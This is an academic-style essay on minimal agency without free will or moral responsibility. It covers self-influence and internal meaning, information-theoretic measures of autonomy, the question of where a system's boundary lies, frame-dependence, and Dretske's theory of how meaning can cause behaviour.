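# Minimal agency without free will or moral responsibility

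## What does the minimal definition of agency say?

An agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one that things merely happen to, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how much a system needs to count as an agent. Minimal agency is the least it needs. One proposal, the minimal definition, is that a system is an agent if its own internal states partly determine its future, and do so because of what they mean. The definition does not mention free will, self-reflection or moral responsibility, and it is interesting largely because it raises the question of whether agency can exist without them.

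We commonly distinguish acting from undergoing. A woman who dives into a river acts, but not if the current sweeps her off her feet, even if her body ends up in the same place. A cause inside the body is not enough for action. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) explains that we do not regard patients with Parkinson's disease as the agents of their tremors, even though the tremors start within them. Having an effect on something is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins by setting aside a very broad sense of agency, in which any two things that affect each other "act" on each other and agents are everywhere. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli 2020) gives the example of a meteorite that hits the Moon, which is an "external agent" only because someone studying the Moon's surface is not concerned with why the meteorite flew as it did.

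A useful notion of agency has to be narrower than that. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a grain of sand in a current with a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. The two paths may look alike, but the larva's is best understood as the work of a system that uses outside input and its own resources to get something done.

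### The standard theory of action

Twentieth-century philosophers mostly held that agency requires intention. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 explained action through intentional action, and intentional action through reasons. Someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will produce it. Her desire supplies the goal and her belief the means, and together they make the movement intelligible from her point of view. If the light also alerts a burglar, alerting him is something she did too, though she didn't mean to, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

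Davidson's work also laid the ground for a causal claim that turns this picture into what philosophers call the standard theory. The claim is that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. An agent is then a being organised so that its beliefs, desires and intentions can cause such movements. The phrase "in the right way" rules out cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slips. Loosening his grip was not an action, even though the right mental states caused the right movement.

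The theory suits adult human beings, and Davidson thought it suited no one else. As Tomczyk reconstructs his reasoning, an agent needs attitudes such as belief, having beliefs requires grasping the difference between truth and falsity, and grasping that difference requires a language. This excludes infants and dogs. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such a notion excludes too much, including children and every artificial system so far, and that it may not even fit adults, who do most daily things automatically.

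This objection is stronger against Davidson than against the standard theory. Other philosophers ascribe beliefs to animals whenever that best explains what the animals do. Some machines may also count as agents under the theory. Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system with states that depict how things are and states that specify how it requires them to be, and, as *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out, their own example is a simple robot. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, using Daniel Dennett's argument that if it helps to explain a system by its beliefs and desires, that is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. So whether the theory excludes machines depends on what one takes a belief to be. Bacteria are harder to include. A philosopher who thinks of beliefs as real inner representations that can be used in reasoning can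 extend the theory to a dog, but hardly to a single cell with no nervous system.

Biologists nevertheless want to say that the cell does something. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, for example, describes agents as things that cause their own changes of state in response to the conditions they meet, whereas the forces on a Newtonian object come from outside it. In a report on biological agency, the Templeton Foundation (2023) answers the common worry that purposes must be an illusion in a creature made of purposeless molecules by replying that atoms have no emotions either, and nobody concludes that emotions are unreal. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists had a more practical motive, because they needed a word for systems that take in information and pursue a task with some independence, whether or not anyone would say those systems have minds. The underlying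 difficulty, according to Pacherie (2026) in *Agency*, is that an account that begins with human intention offers little positive description of simpler forms of agency.

None of this refutes the standard theory. Its defenders can read it as a theory of intentional agency, a central and interesting kind, and accept that there are more basic kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests they should. The minimal definition describes agency of this more basic sort.

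### A composite definition

The minimal definition combines ideas from several authors. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, come close to stating all of it. They argue that patterns of activity in a nervous system have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism, and that causation by an agent is necessary for free will but not sufficient. They also require much more than the minimal definition does. Their eight criteria include a boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings, activity that starts from within, parts too interdependent for any one of them to be the real cause, and a history that gave the system's states their meaning.

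Other definitions require less. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as something that gathers information from its environment, gives it some structure, and uses the result in its next interactions with that environment. They accept that a single electron, with its position and spin, could in principle qualify, and they admit that this is counterintuitive. The "austere" agency that Cameron (1998) describes in *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems* is closer to the minimal definition. In it, states that represent the world combine to cause actions, and the actions change a world that includes the agent. Cameron applies the idea to single cells and to governors, the devices that hold an engine's speed steady.

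Minimal agency has more than one definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also sets out a minimum for agenthood, with five parts: standing intent, perception of a situation, appraisal of what matters in it, constrained selection, and revision after feedback. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues use "minimal agency" in a third sense, for an individual that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings by its own norms.

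Six cases are useful for testing any such definition:

- A stone on a hillside. It has a temperature, a weight, and scratches that a glacier left on it. Almost everyone wants a definition of agency to exclude it.
- A thermostat. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as the room warms, and the bending breaks the circuit that runs the heater. An engineer chose the strip and somebody else chose the setting.
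- A bacterium such as *E. coli*, which swims towards food. It responds to the change in concentration as it moves, not to the absolute level, and the state of its metabolism alters the response.
- A bird that learns to peck red pellets, because the red ones have turned out to be food. Unlike the bacterium's taste for sugar, this habit comes from the bird's own experience.
- A game-playing program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and so built up its own way of evaluating positions.
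- A language model with tools: a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict how a text goes on, and that can also run searches or execute code and then take in the results. For the most part, people set its goals.

### What the words in it mean

The word "partly" rules out two extremes. In the first, which Potter and Mitchell call external determinism, the surroundings settle everything, so anyone who knew the outside conditions could predict the system's behaviour without looking inside it. In the second, a system cut off from its surroundings would fix its whole future but do nothing in the world. Barzegar and colleagues don't count such a system as an agent, however complex it is. The minimal definition doesn't specify how much of its future a system must fix between these extremes, which allows for degrees of agency but also for disagreement about where they begin.

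A little notation makes the idea exact. Write $s_t$ for the state of the system at time $t$ and $e_t$ for the state of its environment. If the next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, e_t)$, the system has self-influence when, in at least one fixed environment $e$, two different present states $s$ and $s'$ lead to different next states:

$$f(s, e) \neq f(s', e).$$

A program that computes each answer from the current input alone has no self-influence from one input to the next. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) denies that such stateless systems are agents. Self-influence does not require exemption from causation, since a system's present state may have causes that predate the system. Rovelli likewise assumes that agency does not conflict with known physical law.

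The definition's reference to the future is not trivial. When one ball strikes another, the laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. We say that the blow changed the ball's later velocity, and not its earlier one, because we treat the past as given. People lack this symmetry. With the same past, they can bring about different futures, but they can't change the past. Rovelli traces the difference to the growth of entropy, which gives large-scale processes their direction in time. The future in the minimal definition is the system's own, but an act also changes the world, and the changed world then affects the agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a 1996 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser that includes this loop. Their agent acts so as to affect what it will sense later.

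Calling something internal assumes that the agent has a boundary. A cell's obvious boundary is its membrane, and Potter and Mitchell describe how information can cross it when matter does not. A receptor molecule sits in the membrane with one end outside the cell and one end inside. When a chemical binds to the outer end, the whole molecule changes shape, and the inner end sets off processes in the cell. Other boundaries are less clear. Barzegar and colleagues count an ant as an agent and, in the right context, the anthill too. When the anthill is the agent, parts of the ant's surroundings fall within the agent's boundary.

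Finally, meaning is what a state stands for or indicates for the system that has it. It need not involve words or consciousness. For the bacterium, a certain chemical signal means food, and Potter and Mitchell would explain this by the survival of ancestors that swam towards the chemical. The phrase "for the system" excludes what philosophers call derived meaning, which depends on users or designers, and leaves original meaning, which does not. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses error to distinguish the two. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the room when there is none is mistaken, whereas a measuring device that gives a wrong reading merely malfunctions, because the reading had meaning only for the people who use the device.

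The definition thus has two conditions, self-influence and internal meaning, and the stone shows why neither is enough. If self-influence were enough, the stone would be an agent, since a warm stone will still be warmer than a cold one after a minute in the same air because it is warmer now. The stone would also qualify if meaning only required that a state indicate something, since its scratches indicate which way the ice once moved, whether or not they indicate this to the stone itself. Requiring both conditions would still not exclude the stone unless the two were connected. Rain may collect in the scratches and wear the stone away faster there, so the scratches do affect its future. But they do so because of their shape, and chiseled grooves of the same shape would have had the same effect. The words "in virtue of" supply the missing connection by requiring that the state make its difference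 because of what it indicates. Whether any physical state can meet that requirement is disputed, and the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory to show that some do.

A design by the physicist James Hartle, which Barzegar and colleagues consider closely related to their own, is a better candidate than the stone. It has a row of memory registers. New information about the surroundings enters the first register, each older record moves along by one, and the oldest disappears. One process builds a model of the world from the stored records. Another combines the model with the newest record to predict what will happen, and the system acts on the prediction. The stored states influence what comes next because the system uses them as records, which the stone never did with its scratches.

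The definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but even when a system meets both conditions, it doesn't determine which of the system's movements are acts. The climber's hand slipped because of what his intention meant to him. The thought of dropping a man unnerved him. The slip was not something he did, even though he was an agent throughout.

### Agency without free will, self-reflection or responsibility

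Free will is control over one's choices. Philosophers usually take it to require real alternatives, or being the source of one's acts, or both. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* defines it as the capacity to determine one's actions in a way that external causes alone do not account for. Read literally, this definition is nearly met by self-influence. Potter and Mitchell's definition is stricter. They say, loosely, that an agent does what it wants, while a being with free will can also want what it wants. An agent without free will would act on its internal states with no say in what they are, and perhaps could not do anything else in the same circumstances. A bacterium that always turned towards sugar given exactly the same chemistry and surroundings would be an example, if bacteria are agents at all.

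Self-reflection is the capacity to represent and assess one's own motives. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this capacity distinguishes persons from other agents, so he allowed for agents that lack it. A person can want a drink and also want not to want it, and can side with one desire against the other. A dog that wants its dinner and goes to the bowl, without any attitude to its own hunger, would be an agent without self-reflection. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) makes a similar distinction between intentional agency and reflective agency, which adds the ability to accept or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.

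Moral responsibility is being a fit target of praise or blame for what one did, and it is where resistance to a thin notion of agency is strongest. According to Tomczyk, most philosophers who try to define autonomous action require a system to be aware of its motives and evaluate them, because only then can it earn credit or blame. They regard this as the essence of a "full-blooded" agent. Dennett's view is more permissive. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents him as holding that every moral agent is an intentional system, but that some intentional systems are not moral agents, with infants and complex animals as the standard examples. A one-year-old who pulls at a tablecloth to get the cake and brings down the plates has acted, and her parents may move the cake next time, but they do not blame her for the plates.

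## How can one measure how far a system fixes its own future?

So far we have treated self-influence as something a system either has or lacks. Since even a stone has it, it would be more informative to measure how much of its future a system fixes. Researchers in artificial life and neuroscience have proposed several such measures. Most use ideas from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

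### Mutual information

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, while a toss of a two-headed coin has none because the outcome is certain. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend reports how a fair coin landed, her report and the toss share one bit when she always tells the truth and none when she answers at random.

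Now write $S$ for the present state of a system, $E$ for the present state of its environment, and $S'$ for the system's next state. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, credit the system with the following quantity, called conditional mutual information:

$$I(S';S \mid E) = H(S' \mid E) - H(S' \mid S, E)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the next state that remains, on average, for someone who knows the environment. The second is what remains for someone who knows the system's present state as well. The difference is what the system's own state adds with the environment held fixed. Exchanging $S$ and $E$ gives what the environment adds with the system held fixed:

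$$I(S';E \mid S) = H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S, E)$$

If chance plays no part, the system and the environment together determine the next state, so the last term in both formulas is zero. The system's score is then $H(S' \mid E)$. This is above zero exactly when the system has self-influence in the all-or-nothing sense, provided that every combination of system and environment states has a nonzero probability.

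### Four one-bit systems

The smallest possible examples have one bit of state and one bit of environment. Here the two bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4.

| System | Rule | Everyday example | $I(S';S \mid E)$ | $I(S';E \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | $S' = S$ | A memory cell that holds its bit | 1 | 0 |
| Reflex | $S' = E$ | A bell that rings while someone presses the button | 0 | 1 |
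| OR | $S' = S \text{ OR } E$ | A stone that cracks in a hard frost and stays cracked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR | $S' = S \text{ XOR } E$ | A lamp that changes between on and off at each press | 1 | 1 |

The latch and the reflex are the two extremes. The OR system, illustrated by the stone, falls between them. If a hard frost comes, the stone ends up cracked whatever state it was in, so its present state contributes nothing. If no frost comes, the stone stays as it was, so its present state fully determines its next one. Each case happens half the time, so the stone's score is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5. The environment gets the same score by the same reasoning, because a frost makes a difference only if the stone is still whole.

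The lamp's present state gives a full bit of information about its next state to someone who knows whether anybody pressed the button, enough to predict it perfectly, but no information to someone who doesn't know about the button. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, gives XOR, the rule this lamp follows, as the standard example of a "complementary" or "synergistic" case, in which only the two causes together predict the result.

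The lamp's two scores add up to two bits, although its next state contains only one. The scores are therefore not shares of a whole. What does add up is this:

$$I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E \mid S) = I(S';E) + I(S';S \mid E)$$

Both versions divide the same total, but one assigns any information that the system and the environment share to the system, while the other assigns it to the environment. A finer method splits the total into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what either could provide, and what they provide only in combination. The 2020 paper notes that researchers still disagree about how to calculate these parts.

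The latch has the highest possible score for self-influence, but nobody would call it an agent. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between the measured autonomy of simple systems and their memory, and memory is all the latch has. Insisting on the word "partly" in the minimal definition would exclude the latch, because nothing outside it affects what it does next, but would not exclude the stone in the frost, whose next state depends on both its present state and the weather. Demanding a higher score would not exclude the latch, which already has the maximum. A self-influence score measures only how much difference a state makes, not whether the state's meaning is why it makes that difference.

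### Measures of autonomy

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed the conditional measure in *Autonomy* as a tentative measure of autonomy, and were surprised at how few others existed. They hold the environment's history fixed, whereas the one-bit examples above needed only its present state. The environment has to be held fixed because it can drive a system's present and future states alike. Suppose that visitors tend to press a doorbell for several seconds. The bell's ringing now then predicts its ringing a moment later, but only because the same finger causes both. With the finger's position held fixed, the bell scores zero.

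The correction can understate how far a system fixes its own future when the system shapes its surroundings. If someone writes all her plans on a wall calendar and keeps to them, the calendar predicts her week almost perfectly. Once we hold the calendar fixed, her intentions seem to add nothing to the prediction. For a system with full control of its environment, Bertschinger and Olbrich's team therefore recommends ignoring the environment and using the plain mutual information $I(S';S)$. Most interesting systems both affect their surroundings and respond to them, and for these neither formula is clearly right.

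The neuroscientist Anil Seth arrived at a similar measure by way of Granger causality, a statistical method for time series. The basic idea, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth put it in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, is that one variable causes another to the extent that it helps to predict it. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, turned this on a system's own past. One first fits a model that predicts the system's next value from the past of the external variables alone, then adds the system's own past values and checks how much smaller the errors become. The score, G-autonomy, is

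$$\log \frac{\text{error variance without the system's own past}}{\text{error variance with it}}$$

G-autonomy is zero if the system's past doesn't help predict its next state. In a simulation of predators and prey, reported in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth found that evolutionary adaptation raised the score, so the measure can track something of biological interest. G-autonomy is also closely related to the measure from information theory. Barnett and his co-authors proved that Granger causality is equivalent to an information measure for normally distributed variables. By the same mathematics, G-autonomy is then proportional to the conditional mutual information between the system's past and its next state.

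Neither measure comes with a threshold that a system must reach. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, instead compare a system's influence on itself with the environment's influence on it. This differs from the view of many theorists, who locate agency in an asymmetry in which the system affects its surroundings more than they affect it. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands object that a simple system's effect on its surroundings is no different in kind from that of any two things that interact, such as wind and the rock it erodes. The revised preprint (2025) states explicitly that a system determines its own future if it influences that future more than the environment does. It treats this condition as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

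Its test case is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which every cell is either live or dead. A cell with exactly three live neighbours will be live at the next step. With exactly two it stays as it is, and with any other number it will be dead. The eight neighbours can be arranged in 256 ways, 28 of which contain exactly two live cells. In the other 228, the neighbours alone determine the outcome. If all arrangements are equally likely and the cell is as often live as dead, its own state contributes 28/256, or about 0.11 bits, of information about its next state, and the neighbourhood contributes about 0.84 bits. The cell has self-influence but falls far short of the threshold. The preprint uses a different comparison, based on the entropies of the two influences, and also applies it to larger patterns. Of the transitions it examines, only the change from an L-shaped group of cells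 to a "blinker", a row of three that flips between horizontal and vertical, favours the pattern over its surroundings.

### Must the system outweigh its environment?

The minimal definition only requires that a system partly fix its future. Requiring the system to fix more than half of its future would be a sharper rule, but it doesn't match the idea of agency well, and in some cases its meaning is unclear. The rule still has some appeal because it seems to separate things that act from things that are acted on.

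One difficulty is that a system can fix half of its own future only if influence over that future can be divided into shares, and the lamp's can't be. The lamp's state and the button each score a full bit, so neither counts for more than the other.

When the scores do differ, the difference may have little to do with the system. In the table, the stone in the frost ties with the weather because half of all nights bring a hard frost. If nothing changed except that the stone lay in a mild valley, where only one night in ten brings a hard frost, its own state would be worth 0.9 bits and the weather about 0.23, so the stone would easily pass the test. If it lay on a mountain where nine nights in ten bring a hard frost, its state would be worth 0.1 bits and the weather again about 0.23, so it would fail.

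The length of the time step matters just as much. Suppose a warm stone in cool air closes half the gap between its temperature and the air's every forty minutes. Starting the stone one degree warmer leaves it about 0.71 degrees warmer after twenty minutes, while making the air one degree warmer throughout adds about 0.29 degrees. After eighty minutes the figures are 0.25 and 0.75. By this measure, the stone's own starting temperature has more effect than the air's over steps shorter than forty minutes, and less over longer ones. Krakauer and his co-authors warn in their 2014 version that the choice of time scale is critical, and that the regularities they look for are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals.

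The threshold also counts against responsiveness, which is a large part of what makes something look like an agent. A driver in heavy traffic brakes and steers mostly in response to other cars, but when she is asleep she responds to very little. If agency required her own state to outweigh her surroundings, she would probably qualify more easily asleep than driving. The 2025 preprint notes a related problem, that a system whose organisation channelled every response into a single outcome would be strongly self-determining but would have no room to make decisions.

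"Partly" is vaguer than "more than half", but it is better because it allows for degrees of self-influence, so a system still counts as an agent when heavy traffic reduces its influence over its own future.

### Prediction and intervention

All of the scores so far are calculated from patterns in what happens, and patterns can mislead about causes. For example, two machines might each have one bit that counts as the system and one that counts as the environment. In one machine, the system keeps its bit and the environment copies it; in the other, the roles are reversed. Each machine is started many times, with 0 and 1 equally often. After the first step, the two bits always agree and never change, so from then on the records of the two machines are identical. In both, $I(S';S)$ is 1, which implies that the system fixes its future completely, but $I(S';S \mid E)$ is 0, which implies that it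 contributes nothing. No calculation on these records could tell the machines apart.

An experimenter can tell the two machines apart by flipping the system's bit while leaving the environment alone. If the system holds its bit, the flipped value stays and the environment soon matches it, but if the system copies the environment, the bit goes back at the next step. The general repair is also to intervene, by setting the system to various states and seeing what follows, instead of using the states it happens to visit. Bertschinger and Olbrich's team defined a causal version of their measure along these lines, for cases where the structure of the interaction is known.

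Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared measures of both kinds on small artificial agents that had evolved to navigate a simulated space. Evolution could alter their wiring, so agents that performed equally well often differed inside. Some sent signals straight from sensors to motors, and others had internal loops. One common measure, the mutual information between sensors and motors, can't detect this difference because it is the same for any two agents with the same input-output behaviour. Albantakis also points out that scores from observed activity depend on the agent's task as well as on the agent. A related causal measure, effective information, sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and averages how much each one changes the probabilities of what comes next. Setting both the stone and the weather this way gives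 the stone in the frost a score of 0.5 in any climate.

Measuring by intervention requires someone who can manipulate the system, or who knows its mechanism well enough to calculate what would happen. They must also decide how often to set each state. Effective information gives all states equal weight, even those the system may never enter on its own, whereas the causal measure from 2008 weights states by how often they actually occur. Intervention also doesn't solve the problem of the lamp. Pressing the button and changing the lamp by hand would show that both matter, but no experiment can determine how much each cause contributes when they work only in combination.

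### Where does the system end?

Every measure above requires a prior choice of boundary between system and environment, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose two bits start as independent fair coin flips and swap values at every step. If only one of them counts as the system, it only reacts to its environment, since its own state gives no information about its next state and the other bit's state gives one full bit. If both count as the system, their joint state gives two bits of information about their next state and fixes their entire future without outside input. Bertschinger and Olbrich's team found that their measure raised doubts about the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment they had started from.

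One might use the measure itself to find the system's boundary, by starting with a small system, adding pieces of its surroundings, and keeping those that raise the score. According to the 2014 version of Krakauer's theory, adding an organism's metabolism to a description of its movements should greatly improve predictions of what it will do, while adding the limbs of some other animal should not. But the 2020 paper points out that the score never falls as the system grows. The procedure therefore gives no reason to exclude anything. According to the paper, precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, and someone would have to choose how large to make it. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* instead counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the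 prediction worse. This gives a definite stopping point, but it needs a score that additions can lower.

Interventions may work better than correlations here too, though they may not yield a fixed boundary. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia modelled a loop of three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment, with an extra connection from the motor back to the sensor. They looked for the most integrated part of the loop, which is roughly the part that would lose the most if it were cut in two. When the extra connection was strong, this part was the sensor and motor, which looks like an agent with an environment outside it. When the connection was weak, it was the whole loop, including the environment. At intermediate strengths, the boundary moved back and forth from moment to moment. Aguilera and his colleagues suggest that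 this movement is a mark of agency, since a system that takes in its surroundings and then closes itself off is in a sense controlling its contact with them. The idea is attractive, but it means that what the agent consists of no longer has a single answer.

The choice of variables causes a similar problem even when everyone agrees where the system ends. If we treat the air temperature as the warm stone's environment and hold it fixed, making the stone one degree hotter now makes it 0.71 degrees hotter twenty minutes later. If we instead treat the heat flowing into or out of the stone as the environment and hold that fixed, the stone is a full degree hotter twenty minutes later. Both descriptions are physically correct, but they give different measures of how far the stone fixes its own future.

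### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a general conclusion from difficulties like these. They define an agent, based on work by Barandiaran and his colleagues, as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that nobody can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system does not determine.

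Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of what acts and observes or as another object in the world. Similarly, a learning program that runs on a neural network could include the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers. Some of the program's important properties, such as which policy is best for it, change with the choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the causal model includes. For this point, Abel and colleagues rely on work by Zachary Kenton and others, who developed a method for discovering agents in causal models and stated that its results are relative to the choice of variables. In some cases one plausible choice reveals an agent and another does not, so the choice can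 affect more than the size of a score.

Deciding whether a system has a goal is no easier. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock can be described as aiming for the bottom of the hill, so we need a criterion to separate these from meaningful goals. Adaptation also needs a criterion, because a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to such a frame.

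Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the argument fails, and it may not follow. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and in motion relative to the platform. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but not on anyone's opinion. Self-influence can be objective in the same way, because once someone has specified the system, the variables, the time step and the interventions, anyone can check the score. Different boundaries need not produce a disagreement either. When one of the two copying bits scores 0 and the pair scores 2, both scores are correct, because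 they describe different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point about boundaries and answer that their argument also rests on the other three choices.

The comparison with motion is limited, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a precise definition of a frame, let alone conversion rules, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. If the choice were arbitrary, Kagan and colleagues would have good reason to worry, since a person could make almost anything an agent by picking a suitable frame. But some frames may be better than others. For example, a frame in which the rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill adds no predictions to those we already get from gravity.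 Abel and colleagues mention that frames could be chosen by how well they predict and explain, in the spirit of Dennett, but they leave this to further research.

Kagan and colleagues also have to choose where to draw a system's boundary. They propose to identify candidates for agency by internal properties, namely whether a system has memory and whether its own activity changes how it processes information. Applying this test requires deciding what is inside the system, and they acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment is often fuzzy, especially when one system operates within another, as they say every living thing does.

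## How can what a state means change what a system does?

Besides self-influence, the minimal definition requires that a system's states change what it does because of what they mean. It isn't obvious that anything could meet this condition. A brain state moves a muscle through its electrical and chemical properties, and a computer state flips a switch through its voltage. What the state means seems to play no part in either process.

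In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske describes a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings mean something, but he wrote that their meaning "is irrelevant to their having this effect". Nonsense syllables on the same note would have broken the glass too. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that he was looking for cases where a thing's meaning is causally relevant to what it does.

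Human action ought to supply plenty of cases in which what a state means changes what a system does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes raising his arm to turn on his computer. Neurophysiology can presumably explain why the arm moved, so it is unclear what his desire to write a paper contributes. The difficulty is greatest for materialists, who think the mind is entirely physical. Dretske (2004) says they have a hard time explaining how mental states could affect behaviour at all. Materialists can say that a belief is a brain state and has effects as other physical states do, but they still have to explain whether its being about, say, beer in the fridge matters to those effects. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick came from Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke.

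Lalor also discusses a comparison between meaning and money. A shopkeeper accepts a twenty-dollar bill because it looks right. The bill is genuine because of its history, but a good forgery would have bought the same groceries. Meaning seems to be like genuineness, since it depends on how a state is related to things outside the system, while a muscle responds only to the signals that reach it. If we could replace a brain state with a physically identical one that meant nothing, the muscle would contract just the same. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the fear that meaning has no effect on what a system does "epiphobia". If the fear is justified, nothing satisfies the minimal definition of agency, including people.

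### Triggering causes and structuring causes

Dretske sets out to explain behaviour rather than movement. If someone else pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the rat hasn't pressed the lever, because behaviour needs a cause inside the animal. Dretske therefore identifies behaviour with the process of an internal state $C$ causing a movement $M$, and treats the movement as the product of that process. We can then ask what triggered the process, or why $C$ causes $M$ and not some other movement.

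*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference between triggering and structuring causes with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, and the strip closed a circuit that powered the door's motor. The rising temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the earlier event that arranged the system so that this trigger has this effect. Finding it requires asking why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. A description of the strip and the circuit, however detailed, would not reveal the reason.

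A structuring cause can involve what a state indicates. For Dretske, indication is roughly reliable correlation. An unusually wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of good growth and, in dry country, a wet year. The curve of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature of the room, which is why the engineer connected it to the heater. If the strip had bent at random, she would have used something else. So the strip controls the heater partly because of what it indicates.

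This doesn't yet solve the problem, because the explanation relies on the engineer's beliefs and aims, and we wanted to know how beliefs and aims can make a difference at all. Dretske proposes that learning can do the engineer's job without relying on anyone's thoughts.

### The bird and the red pellets

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions:

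1. Internal states of some type $R$ are correlated with a feature $E$ of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
3. It learns this partly because $R$-states are correlated with $E$.

An output of type $B$ is an action when an $R$-state causes it by the route that learning established. A system is an agent if it performs actions. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, have asked why evolution or design could not take the place of learning.

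Butlin applies the conditions to one of our six test cases, the bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, so the first condition holds. At first this state has no special connection with pecking. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. After this happens several times, the visual state comes to cause pecking, which satisfies the second condition.

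The third condition concerns why this visual state came to control the bird's pecking. Pebbles and green pellets produce other visual states, but only red pellets are food, so only pecks made in the red-pellet state regularly brought a reward. If that state had occurred at random, pecking in it would have brought food no more often than pecking at any other time, and the bird would not have learned the habit.

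A second bird might have eyes that are connected to its brain a little differently, so that green pellets produce in it the same state that red pellets produce in the first bird. If both birds live in an aviary where only the red pellets are food, that state will come to cause pecking in the first bird but not in the second. The two states are physically alike, so what they are made of can't explain why they come to have different effects. The effects differ because the state indicates red pellets in the first bird and green pellets in the second.

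When the trained bird sees a pellet, the pellet produces the visual state and the state produces the peck. Meaning helps to explain why the state produces the peck, but it is not an extra link in this chain. According to Dretske, when a state gains control of a movement because of what it indicates, it acquires the function of indicating that thing and so comes to represent it. He is willing to say that the bird now believes, in a thin sense, that there is a red pellet in front of it. Dretske follows Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong in thinking of beliefs as maps by which we steer.

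The state acquires its function, and with it a meaning in Dretske's full sense, only after the correlation has helped to establish the connection. Indication therefore explains why the connection first formed, before the state had a meaning in this sense. A defender of the minimal definition can reply that the bird keeps learning after the state has acquired its function, since each rewarded peck helps to maintain the habit. But the claim is still modest, because Dretske has found a causal role only for the correlation from which he constructs meaning. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks of meaning as something more.

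### Do animals learn like this?

The theory requires that the nervous system contain identifiable indicators, and that learning connect them to movements because of what they indicate. Lockery and Stich compared the theory with what neuroscientists knew in 1989 and found that it fitted quite well.

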